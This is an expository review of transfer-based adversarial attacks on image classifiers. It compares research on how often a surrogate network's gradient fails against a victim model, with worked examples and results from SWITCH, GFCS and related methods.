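# Surrogate gradients in attacks on image classifiers: how often they fail and how far the failure is overestimated

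## How an attack uses a surrogate network's gradient

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The most direct way to make one uses the classifier's own gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the output. An attacker who targets a commercial service or a closed device does not have that gradient. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced adversarial examples to computer vision in 2014, also found that an image that fools one network often fools another. Researchers call this transfer. It allows an attacker to compute the gradient on their own network, the surrogate, and use the result against the network under attack, the victim. Researchers disagree about how often the surrogate's gradient fails, partly because they count different events as failures.

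### Images, scores and losses

An image classifier takes an image as a vector of D numbers, one for each colour channel at each pixel. Inception-v3, a common test network, takes colour images 299 pixels square, so D is 299 × 299 × 3, or 268,203. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each of C classes and predicts the class with the highest score. C is 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

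An attack needs a single number that rises as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines as the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.69. For untargeted attacks, *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) instead uses the margin loss, which is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class. If the correct class scores 9 and the strongest wrong class scores 6, the margin loss is −3, and the prediction changes when it passes zero. The cross-entropy loss has no fixed value at which the prediction changes, because a network can be right with a probability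 of 0.3 on the true class, if every other class has less, and wrong with 0.45, if another class has 0.5.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is also a vector of D numbers. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes with one input value, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. The surrogate and the victim can take the same image as input, so their gradients are vectors in the same space. The cosine of the angle between them, called the gradient alignment, is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

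### From one step to many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. They treated the loss as a linear function in the neighbourhood of the image. If no input value may change by more than ε, the best move on a linear function is to change every value by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

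$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that so small a change works because its effects add up across pixels. If a linear unit has n weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts its output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. With ε at 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the method raised the error rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 99.9 percent for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4 percent for a deeper network.

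A linear approximation gets worse with distance, so later attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one unit out of 255 at a time and clipped the result back into the permitted range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points within that range and restarted the attack many times. Their version goes by the name of projected gradient descent, or PGD, although here it climbs the loss. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, write the general step as

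$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\,(x_t + \eta\, g_t)$$

where η is the step length, g is the suitably normalised gradient, and Π is the projection, which returns any image that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences.

The budget depends on how one measures distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Under this norm, g is the sign of the gradient, and projection clips each value separately. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole perturbation. Here g is the gradient divided by its own length, and projection shrinks a perturbation that has grown too long. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, follows common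 practice with an l-infinity limit of 16/255. Lord and colleagues allow an l2 length of √(0.001·D), which is about 16.4 for Inception-v3. Spread evenly over the image, that is a change of roughly 8/255 in each value, half of what the l-infinity limit allows. A success rate under one of these budgets is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the other. Under either norm, pixel values must also stay within their legal range.

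None of these procedures is certain to work, even when the attacker has the victim's own gradient, as Kurakin and colleagues point out. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2 percent of images when it used that network's own gradient, while ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6 percent. Against another network, VGG-16, the single step computed on ResNet-50 succeeded on 54.6 percent of images and the ten steps on only 36.5 percent. Evidently, an attack that raises the surrogate's loss further does not always do the same to the victim's.

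The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong class, and typically raises the log-probability of that class instead of lowering that of the true one. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) counts an untargeted example as transferred if it changes the predictions of both networks, even to different classes. For targeted transfer, both networks must predict the same wrong class.

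### What the victim gives away

An attacker who cannot submit any images to the victim cannot test an altered image before the attack. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, assume this case and consider it the most realistic. Their attacker gathers data of the same kind as the victim's training data, trains a surrogate on it, and uses the surrogate to prepare the altered image.

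Other attackers can submit images and read the class scores. In principle, they can estimate the gradient without a surrogate by raising and lowering each input value slightly, one at a time, and comparing the two losses. This takes two queries per coordinate, or more than 530,000 for a single gradient at Inception-v3's resolution, and the gradient is out of date after the next step. Methods that probe random directions need fewer queries, but still many. If the victim returns only the name of the top class, the attacker learns nothing from a change in the image until the label flips. Attacks such as the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues work in this setting too, but they need many more queries.

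How an attacker can use a surrogate gradient depends on what queries they can make to the victim model. Without queries, they can only use it to build the whole perturbation offline, by running FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, before submitting the finished image to the victim. This is a transfer attack in the strict sense. The attacker gets no feedback from the victim while building the perturbation, so errors in early steps go uncorrected in later ones.

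An attacker with access to the victim's scores can test each surrogate gradient before relying on it. Lord and colleagues move the image a fixed distance along the gradient, query the victim, and keep the step only if the victim's loss has risen. If it has not, they try the same distance in the opposite direction. The test takes at most two queries per gradient. Their algorithm tries other directions only when the surrogate gradients have failed to raise the loss.

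Cheng and colleagues make looser use of the surrogate. They estimate the victim's gradient from random probes, but tilt each probe towards the surrogate's gradient:

$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, w$$

Here v is the surrogate gradient scaled to length 1, w is a random unit vector perpendicular to it, and λ sets the strength of the tilt. The attacker shifts the image slightly along the probe direction u, measures the change in the victim's loss, multiplies u by that change, and averages over many probes. If the loss falls along a probe, its sign is reversed in the average, so a surrogate gradient that points the wrong way does not by itself ruin the estimate. Biased probing also works when the victim returns only labels. Brunner and colleagues used a surrogate's gradient to steer the random moves of the Boundary Attack and reported that surrogates too weak for direct transfer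 could still help.

### Three things that "failure" can mean

A researcher who says that a surrogate gradient failed may mean any of three things. The gradient may barely agree with the victim's gradient, as measured by the cosine between them. A step along it may not have raised the victim's loss, which is measured by step success, the share of steps that do raise it. Or the victim may never have misclassified the image within the budget, which is measured by the attack success rate. One of these failures can happen without the others, as a small example shows.

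Take an image of just two pixels and let the victim's gradient there be (4, 3), which has length 5. For a short step along a direction of length 1, the change in the victim's loss is approximately the step length times the inner product of the direction with the gradient. That inner product is in turn the length of the victim's gradient times the cosine. (Demontis and colleagues accordingly find that transfer depends on the size of the victim's gradient as well as on the alignment, and also on how variable the surrogate's loss is.)

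| Direction | Inner product with (4, 3) | Cosine | Approximate change in loss for a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | −3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The direction (1, 0) is about 37 degrees off the victim's gradient but gives four fifths of the greatest possible increase in loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that, in general, a direction "need only have positive dot product with the gradient", provided that the step is large enough. The direction (0, −1) lowers the loss, but its opposite raises it by 0.3, so an attacker who can test both signs on the victim finds a usable step after one wasted query. An offline attacker can't run this test. Neither sign of (−0.6, 0.8) helps, at least to first order. This two-dimensional example is a poor guide to how small a useful cosine can be, because the answer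 changes greatly when D is in the hundreds of thousands.

An l-infinity attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components, so two surrogates with similar cosines to the victim's gradient can give very different gains. Suppose the victim's gradient is (4, 3) and the surrogates' gradients are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosines with the victim's gradient are 0.86 and 0.74. The first surrogate gives the sign step (1, 1), whose inner product with the victim's gradient is 7. The second gives (1, −1), whose inner product is 1, so the wrong sign on one small component removes six sevenths of the gain.

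The angle between a step and the victim's gradient predicts the change in loss even less reliably when the step is longer. Suppose that moving the image by (a, b) changes the victim's loss by 4a + 3b − 10a² + 10b². The gradient at the start is still (4, 3), but the surface now curves. A step of 0.1 along (1, 0) raises the loss by 0.3, but a step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.5. Along (0, −1), where the gradient predicts a lower loss, a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2, but a step of 0.5 raises it by 1. A step can also raise the loss without changing the prediction. If the margin loss starts at −3 and each step adds 0.3, the attacker needs more than ten successful steps to change the prediction, and the budget may run out first.

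Real networks show the same separation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks and found that the cosines between their gradients were close to 0. Yet when they altered 100 images with a single gradient step on one network, each of the other four misclassified between 75 and 93 percent of them. These surrogates therefore failed by the first meaning but mostly succeeded by the third. The budget was large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a scale of 255, nearly three times what Lord and colleagues allow. Liu and colleagues explain the result by the boundaries between classes, which lay close together across the networks in a plot around one example image. In the same plot, even a move against the gradient of VGG-16 left the region of the correct class sooner than a random move did,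 which they attribute to curvature. Mądry and colleagues also observed successful perturbations whose inner product with the gradient at the original image was negative.

The dispute has three main positions. Cheng and colleagues hold that transfer attacks succeed too rarely because they cannot adjust when the surrogate's gradient points to a region where the victim still classifies correctly. Lord and colleagues say the failure of surrogate gradients is "generally overestimated". They hold that transfer typically succeeds, and that a search that can query the victim needs alternative directions only occasionally. Katzir and Elovici argue that people instead overestimate how often transfer succeeds, since an attacker who cannot risk a failed attempt has no practical way of knowing in advance whether a particular image will transfer. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*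 (2025) repeats this judgement.

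## The case that surrogate gradients often fail

Most of the papers that treat surrogate gradients as unreliable appeared between 2016 and 2020, before Lord and colleagues disputed the idea. Together they make a strong case that, on large networks, the surrogate's gradient has little in common with the victim's, even at the unaltered image. The two gradients diverge further as the attack changes the image, and an attacker who works offline cannot tell that this is happening. An image that does not transfer early therefore tends never to transfer, although other attacks can still find a successful alteration within the same budget.

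### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Until 2016, researchers had studied transfer mainly on small images. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained it by a close alignment between adversarial perturbations and a network's weights, and had tested this idea on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes. Liu and colleagues checked whether anything similar held for ImageNet. They chose 100 photographs that five networks all classified correctly, computed each network's gradient at each photograph, and averaged the cosine for every pair of networks:

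| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The three ResNets differ mainly in their number of layers, yet their gradients are barely more aligned than those of unrelated designs. A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of 87.7 degrees. To first order, a short step along such a surrogate gradient raises the victim's loss 4 percent as much as an equally long step along the victim's own gradient. For GoogLeNet and a ResNet, the figure is 1 percent. Liu and colleagues called the gradients "almost orthogonal" and concluded that the explanation from the smaller data sets does not carry over to ImageNet.

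These numbers measure only the angles between gradients. Liu and colleagues computed them with full access to all five networks, before any attack had changed the image. The numbers are also averages. An average cosine of 0.02 can include many photographs with a negative cosine, for which a short step along the surrogate's gradient lowers the victim's loss, but the number of such photographs can't be determined from the average alone.

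The outcome of Liu and colleagues' offline attacks depended heavily on the size of the change to the image. They used Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, to raise the surrogate's loss over many steps, and controlled the size of the change through Adam's learning rate. With a low rate, the root-mean-square change was between 1.2 and 1.6 on a scale of 255. Every altered image fooled the surrogate, but the other four networks still classified 84 to 100 percent of them correctly, depending on the pair of networks. With a higher rate, the change was about 23, and the other networks classified only 5 to 39 percent correctly. The budget of Lord and colleagues lies between these two sizes, so neither result applies to it directly.

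Liu and colleagues themselves emphasised the second result and held that untargeted examples transfer well. But a change of 23 is large enough to cause some misclassification without any gradient. When they added Gaussian noise of that size instead, the five networks misclassified between 14 and 33 percent of the images. Noise therefore accounts for part of the success at the large budget, but clearly not most of it.

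Their plot of class regions around one example image suggests why attacks failed at the small budget. VGG-16's region for the correct class contained a small hole close to the original photograph. VGG-16 misclassified images inside the hole, but the other networks had no such hole and still classified them correctly. A careful optimiser finds such holes because it searches for the smallest change that makes the surrogate misclassify the image, and that change may work only on the surrogate.

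### Boundaries that do not match

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) argued that the main weakness of transfer attacks is that they fail when the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes, does not closely match the victim's. An offline attack pushes the image across the surrogate's boundary. If the victim's boundary lies further out in that direction, the victim still classifies the image correctly, however high the surrogate's loss. Brunner and colleagues warned that once a defender reduces transferability, a direct transfer attack may achieve nothing even after thousands of iterations.

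They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The victim was Inception-v3, which returned only its top label, and the surrogate was a related network, Inception-ResNet-v2. Each photograph had a randomly chosen target class, and the attack succeeded if the victim assigned that class to an image within an l2 distance of 25.89 of the original. The table gives the share of photographs on which two of the attacks had succeeded after a given number of queries:

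| Attack | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the surrogate's gradient | 7% | 8% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Boundary Attack without a surrogate | 1% | 3% | 10% | 17% | 33% |

The low success rates in the first row are a poor guide to untargeted attacks, which are much easier. The change across the row is more informative. Brunner and colleagues called the transfer attack "hit-and-miss" because it succeeded very early or, in most cases, not at all. Another 14,500 queries raised its success rate by only two percentage points. The Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the target class and moves gradually towards the original, was slower at first but kept succeeding on more images.

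The same surrogate helped somewhat when Brunner and colleagues used it to bias the Boundary Attack's random moves rather than determine them. It raised success after 15,000 queries from 33 to 38 percent. When they also used smooth noise patterns and a mask that concentrates the changes where the two images differ most, adding the surrogate lowered success from 72 to 69 percent after 10,000 queries but raised it from 80 to 85 percent after 15,000. Brunner and colleagues attributed the small, uneven benefit to a weak surrogate. They argued that a poor match between the surrogate's and the target's decision boundaries only slows their attack, whereas it would make a direct transfer attack fail completely.

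### No way to correct a wrong direction

A year later, Cheng and colleagues attributed the low success of transfer attacks to the lack of any such correction. Each step raises the surrogate's loss, which is the only measure available, so the attack appears to be working even when the victim's loss has fallen.

They also found that the surrogate's gradient is useful at the beginning of an attack but becomes less useful and needs more adjustment as the attack proceeds. With ResNet-152 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as victim, they ran an attack on ImageNet photographs that used the victim's scores as feedback. At each iteration, they compared the surrogate's gradient with the victim's true gradient, which the attack itself could not use. The average cosine similarity between the two fell during the attack, as did the weight that their method gave to the surrogate.

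Liu and colleagues measured their cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 on unaltered photographs. If alignment declines in the same way for their networks, it would be even lower later in an attack. Two features of the experiment by Cheng and colleagues limit this inference. First, they moved the image along a gradient estimated from both random probes and the surrogate, and an offline attack would have moved it along a different path. Second, if the average excludes images once the victim misclassifies them, part of the decline reflects the harder images that remain.

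Cheng and colleagues also showed what it costs to trust the surrogate too much. They compared a strong fixed tilt of their random probes towards the surrogate's gradient (λ = 0.5) with no tilt and with one that they adjusted during the attack. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.05, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, untargeted success rates were as follows:

| Victim | No surrogate | Strong fixed tilt | Adjusted tilt |
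|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 94.4% | 85.4% | 93.8% |
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 95.1% | 99.0% |

The attack did worse with a strong fixed tilt than with no surrogate. Adjusting the tilt nearly restored the original success rate, and successful attacks then needed 37 to 49 percent fewer queries on average than those without a surrogate. Under the l2 norm, the fixed tilt lowered the success rate by only one or two percentage points. The surrogate's gradient evidently contained useful information about all three victims, but the attacker needed feedback from the victim to know how much to rely on it.

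### Checking each step on the victim

Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proposed a much simpler correction in *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Two of them, Shuyu Cheng and Jun Zhu, had also worked on the 2019 paper. The 2020 paper starts from the same complaint, that transfer attacks do badly when they are targeted or when surrogate and victim differ greatly in structure, mainly because the surrogate's gradient "deviates too much from the true gradient".

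Their attack, SWITCH, requires a victim that returns its class scores. The untargeted version uses the margin loss, and each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's gradient at the current image and move the image a fixed distance along it.
2. Submit the result to the victim. If the victim's loss is at least as high as before, keep the step and begin the next iteration.
3. Otherwise, go back and move the same distance in the opposite direction. Submit that image too, and keep it if the loss is at least as high as before.
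4. If both steps lower the loss, take the one that lowers it less and carry on.

Suppose the margin loss is −3. A step along the surrogate's gradient lowers it to −3.2, so SWITCH takes the opposite step instead, which raises it to −2.7. In the next iteration, the two directions give −2.9 and −2.8. Both are worse than −2.7, but SWITCH moves to −2.8 anyway. A second version, SWITCH-RGF, avoids this by estimating a new direction from about 50 random probes whenever neither step raises the loss.

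The opposite step relies on the loss being roughly linear over that distance. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption can fail when the step is too long, or when the surrogate gradient is so nearly perpendicular to the victim's that curvature determines the result.

They ran the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels square. They drew 1,000 images from each dataset and allowed 10,000 queries per image. The surrogate was ResNet-110 for both CIFAR datasets and ResNet-101 for TinyImageNet. The l2 budget was 1.0 on CIFAR and 2.0 on TinyImageNet. Spread evenly over the image, either budget changes each pixel value by about 4.6/255, a little over half of what Lord and colleagues allow. Each step covered a tenth of the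 budget.

#### How often a step failed

In untargeted attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, Ma and colleagues found that 50 to 62 percent of iterations triggered a switch away from the surrogate's gradient, depending on the victim and the norm. The highest figure was for PyramidNet-272, a very deep residual network, on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm. Step success was therefore 38 to 50 percent, which is no better than an attacker would do on a linear loss by choosing at random between the gradient and its opposite.

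The figure comes from an attack with feedback and is a percentage of iterations, not of images on which the surrogate fails. It pools the iterations of all images, so images on which the attack stalls for thousands of iterations count the most. Against WRN-28, a wide residual network, 60.5 percent of iterations on CIFAR-10 triggered a switch under the l2 norm, yet an attack that never switched still succeeded on 80.5 percent of images.

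In untargeted attacks, the opposite step raised the loss above its previous value in 60 to 92 percent of the cases where SWITCH tried it. Neither direction raised the loss in about 25 percent of iterations against PyramidNet-272 on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, but in only 4 to 7 percent on CIFAR-100 under the l-infinity norm. These figures are the share of iterations that switched direction multiplied by the share of switches that did not raise the loss. If the loss were linear, both directions would almost never fail in the same iteration, so curvature caused a substantial part of the failures at this step length.

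#### How often an image failed

To find out how much the correction matters for the final result, Ma and colleagues ran a version called NO SWITCH, which follows the surrogate's gradient at every step. It submits each new image to the victim only to check whether the attack has succeeded, so the image changes as it would in an offline attack. NO SWITCH still has an advantage over an offline attack, because it succeeds if any image along the path works, while an offline attacker has to choose one without knowing which would work.

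The next table gives the share of images that the victim misclassified in untargeted attacks under the l2 norm. The last column is for an attack that estimates the gradient from random probes and uses no surrogate.

| Victim | NO SWITCH | SWITCH | SWITCH-RGF | Random probes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | |
| PyramidNet-272 | 39.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GDAS | 77.1% | 95.5% | 100% | 98.9% |
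| WRN-28 | 80.5% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| WRN-40 | 82.3% | 97.1% | 100% | 100% |
| *TinyImageNet* | | | | |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 17.8% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 16.1% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 96.1% |

On TinyImageNet, the uncorrected surrogate gradient (NO SWITCH) failed on 74 to 84 percent of the images. It failed because it lacked a good direction, not because the budget was too small. Within the same distance of the original, random probing found a successful alteration for at least 94 percent of the images against every victim (last column).

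Attacks using surrogate gradients failed less often on CIFAR-100. Under the l2 norm, NO SWITCH succeeded on 68.5 to 84.2 percent of CIFAR-100 images, and SWITCH on 95.7 to 98.5 percent. Under the l-infinity norm, with a budget of 8/255, NO SWITCH succeeded on 81.8 to 92.1 percent of images in CIFAR-100 but only 33.4 to 49.3 percent in TinyImageNet. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-100 could reasonably have concluded that surrogate gradients usually work.

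Most successes came early, as Brunner and colleagues had also seen. When NO SWITCH succeeded on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, the median number of queries was between 9 and 21, depending on the victim. On TinyImageNet it was between 35 and 44. The attacks that failed ran for up to 10,000 steps. A few attacks succeeded late, which raised the average on TinyImageNet to several hundred queries, but taking more steps clearly did not make up for the lack of correction.

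The results fit poorly with one part of the diagnosis by Ma and colleagues. If a difference in structure were the main obstacle, attacks computed on ResNet-110 should have transferred best to other residual networks. They did worst against PyramidNet-272, a residual network, and nearly twice as well against GDAS, a network found by automated architecture search. Liu and colleagues had found something similar on ImageNet, where images altered on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images altered on the two deeper ResNets. Similarity in architecture is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a surrogate will work.

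If the success rate rises from 16 percent with NO SWITCH to 97 percent with SWITCH merely because the attack may reverse direction, then either the surrogate's gradient or its opposite must be a useful direction most of the time. That counts against calling the surrogate useless. But testing both directions contributes a good deal by itself. With a random vector in place of the surrogate's gradient, SWITCH still reached 81.8 percent against WRN-28 when it could try both directions, about as much as the real gradient achieved there without the test.

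The reversal was not always enough, either. On CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, PyramidNet-272 misclassified 77.2 percent of the images from SWITCH and 92.8 percent of those from SWITCH-RGF. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches by the maximum amount allowed and needs no surrogate, succeeded on every image.

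## The case that the failure is overestimated

Two years after SWITCH, Lord and colleagues published a similarly structured attack but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that researchers who combined surrogates with queries were pursuing transfer "too timidly", since the search only occasionally needs an alternative to the surrogate's gradient. Their attack fooled three ImageNet networks with a median of 4 to 18 queries, but without the alternatives it failed on 24 to 62 percent of images. Both results come from the same surrogate, so the claim that failure is overestimated depends on whether one counts failed steps or failed attacks.

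### Gradient first, coimage second

Lord and colleagues named their attack GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". Like SWITCH, it requires a victim that returns its class scores, and it tries the surrogate's normalised margin-loss gradient first and then, if necessary, the opposite direction. Unlike SWITCH, it never keeps a step that fails to raise the victim's loss. After each successful step, the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image, and the attack ends when the victim's prediction changes.

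The victim's scores also determine which two classes enter the loss. If the victim ranks "sled dog" first and "wolf" second, the attacker differentiates the surrogate's score for "wolf" minus its score for "sled dog", even when the surrogate ranks "fox" second. An offline attacker has to guess the victim's strongest wrong class from the surrogate.

An attacker with several surrogates tries their loss gradients in random order. Only when all of them have failed in both directions does the attacker turn to the fallback, which Tashiro, Song and Ermon had proposed in 2020 under the name of output diversified sampling, or ODS. The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class and computes the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's class scores:

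$$d = \frac{\nabla_x\,(w^\top f(x))}{\lVert \nabla_x\,(w^\top f(x)) \rVert_2}$$

Here f(x) is the list of the surrogate's scores and w is the list of weights. The attacker tests a step in both directions along d and draws new weights until a step raises the victim's loss, then goes back to the loss gradients.

At this point, SWITCH-RGF instead probes random directions in the full image space. Lord and colleagues consider this wasteful because almost all of those directions have no effect on a network's scores. A network is approximately linear near any given image, so a small change δ to the image changes the scores by approximately Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each class and one column for each input value, and each row is the gradient of one class score. If δ is perpendicular to every row, no score changes. Any direction that does change a score has a component in the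 coimage, the space formed by all combinations of the rows.

For Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the Jacobian J of the scores has 1,000 rows and 268,203 columns. Its coimage therefore has at most 1,000 dimensions, and at least 267,203 dimensions of the input space have no first-order effect on the scores. A random input direction typically has only about 6 percent of its length in a given 1,000-dimensional subspace, since √(1,000/268,203) ≈ 0.06.

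A small example shows how the fallback can find a useful step when the margin loss does not. Suppose an image has four values and a surrogate has three classes, with score gradients of (2, 0, 0, 0) for the correct class, (0, 1, 0, 0) for the strongest wrong class and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the third. The gradient of the margin loss is then (−2, 1, 0, 0). If the victim's gradient is (1, 2, 1, 5), the inner product is 0, so a step in either direction along the margin gradient does not help. Weighting the three score gradients by random values of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.8 gives (1, 0.6, 0.8, 0). Its inner product with the victim's gradient is 3, so a short step in that direction raises the victim's loss. However, no choice of weights changes the fourth value, to which the victim is most sensitive, because the surrogate's scores do not depend on it. The fallback saves queries only if the victim is sensitive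 to much the same directions as the surrogate.

The gradient of the margin loss is one of these combinations, with a weight of 1 on the strongest wrong class, −1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. Lord and colleagues therefore regard the fallback as a more general kind of gradient transfer. That fairly describes where the information comes from, but an attacker who runs FGSM or PGD on a surrogate uses only the loss gradient, which was the subject of the older complaint.

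### Success with and without the fallback

Lord and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, each on 2,000 ImageNet validation images that the victim classified correctly. The l2 budget was √(0.001·D), each step had length 2, and the attacker could make up to 10,000 queries per image. One series of attacks used ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, and another used four surrogates: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. They also ran the attack with loss gradients only. The table gives the share of images that the victim misclassified, along with the median number of queries for the full attack with one surrogate.

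| Victim | Median queries, one surrogate | GFCS, one surrogate | Loss gradients only, one surrogate | GFCS, four surrogates | Loss gradients only, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 100% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 99.95% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 99.40% | 80.20% |

The low medians are the most striking result, but they do not show how much the attack relies on the fallback. Lord and colleagues prefer medians to means because a few images need very many queries. Without the fallback, the median image for Inception-v3 is a failure, but for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 they report the same median with and without it, since more than half of the images succeed quickly on loss gradients alone. The loss gradient achieved the median of 6 queries, but the 99.9 percent success rate depended on the fallback for two images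 in five. A reader who sees only "6 queries, 99.9 percent" could easily credit the loss gradient with both.

Earlier attacks with ResNet-152 as the surrogate also succeeded on at least 95 percent of the images, so the advantage of GFCS is that it needs fewer queries. With its original settings, the tilted probing of Cheng, Dong and colleagues needed medians of 128, 62 and 282 queries against the three victim models. But a longer step and fewer probes per step closed much of the gap with GFCS.

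The opposite ablation, an attack with ODS directions only and the same step length of 2, succeeded on 98.5 to 99.9 percent of the images, with medians of 15, 11 and 36 queries. Using the loss gradient therefore cuts the median number of queries by half or more, but random combinations of the surrogate's class-score gradients are enough for the high success rate. This supports the claim that a surrogate is very useful to an attacker who can query the victim much more than it supports the claim that the surrogate's loss gradient rarely fails.

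The pattern does not depend entirely on a large perturbation limit. When Lord and colleagues reduced the l2 limit to 5, less than half its usual value for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, GFCS was still the most successful attack at low query counts, but with a single surrogate its final success rate was slightly below that of some competitors.

### Few failed steps, many failed attacks

With one surrogate and no fallback, the attack can't recover once a step has failed in both directions, because the gradient at a given image is always the same and the attacker has nothing else to try. The ablation can therefore be used to estimate how often a step fails.

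Suppose an attack on VGG-16 needs five successful steps. That is a plausible number, because the median attack takes six queries and each step costs one or two. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the success rate of 58.55 percent gives

$$p^5 = 0.5855, \qquad p = 0.5855^{1/5} \approx 0.90$$

A step would then succeed 90 percent of the time, and the attack would still fail on more than 40 percent of the images. The estimated success rate per step is 84 percent if we assume three steps and 95 percent if we assume ten. For ResNet-50, the estimate is 95 percent with five steps. Attacks on Inception-v3 take more steps, and the estimate there is 91 percent with ten.

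Steps on the same image are unlikely to be independent, since some images are harder than others, but this changes the result very little. The attack on VGG-16 succeeded on 1,171 of 2,000 images and failed on 829. If each successful attack took five steps, the share of steps that succeeded ranges from 88 percent (5,855 of 6,684), if every failure came at the first step, to 92 percent (9,171 of 10,000), if every failure came at the fifth.

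These percentages overstate the quality of the surrogate's gradient in one respect, because a step in the opposite direction also counts as a success. They may also understate it, because a test can fail even when the direction is good. For VGG-16 and ResNet-50 the budget is about 12.3, so a little over six steps in a straight line use it up. After that, the projection can cancel most of the step.

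The figures of Ma and colleagues are closer to the ImageNet estimates than the conclusions of the two papers suggest. In 4 to 25 percent of the iterations of their attacks on CIFAR classifiers, neither the surrogate's gradient nor its opposite raised the loss, and the ImageNet estimates fall within that range. Their higher figure of 50 to 62 percent is for the surrogate's gradient alone.

The word "occasional" is therefore accurate for steps but misleading for images. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the ablation implies that the attacker needed the fallback at least once for about 24 percent of images when attacking ResNet-50, 41 percent when attacking VGG-16 and 62 percent when attacking Inception-v3. Lord and colleagues call the images that depend on both parts of the attack a "relatively small group". That description fits the attacks with four surrogates much better than those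 with one.

They also plotted, for each image, the queries used for loss gradients against those used for the fallback. Against Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on a large, dense cluster of easy images within about ten queries, with little or no use of the fallback. Harder images outside this cluster that needed both loss gradients and the fallback typically took about ten times as many queries for the fallback as for loss gradients.

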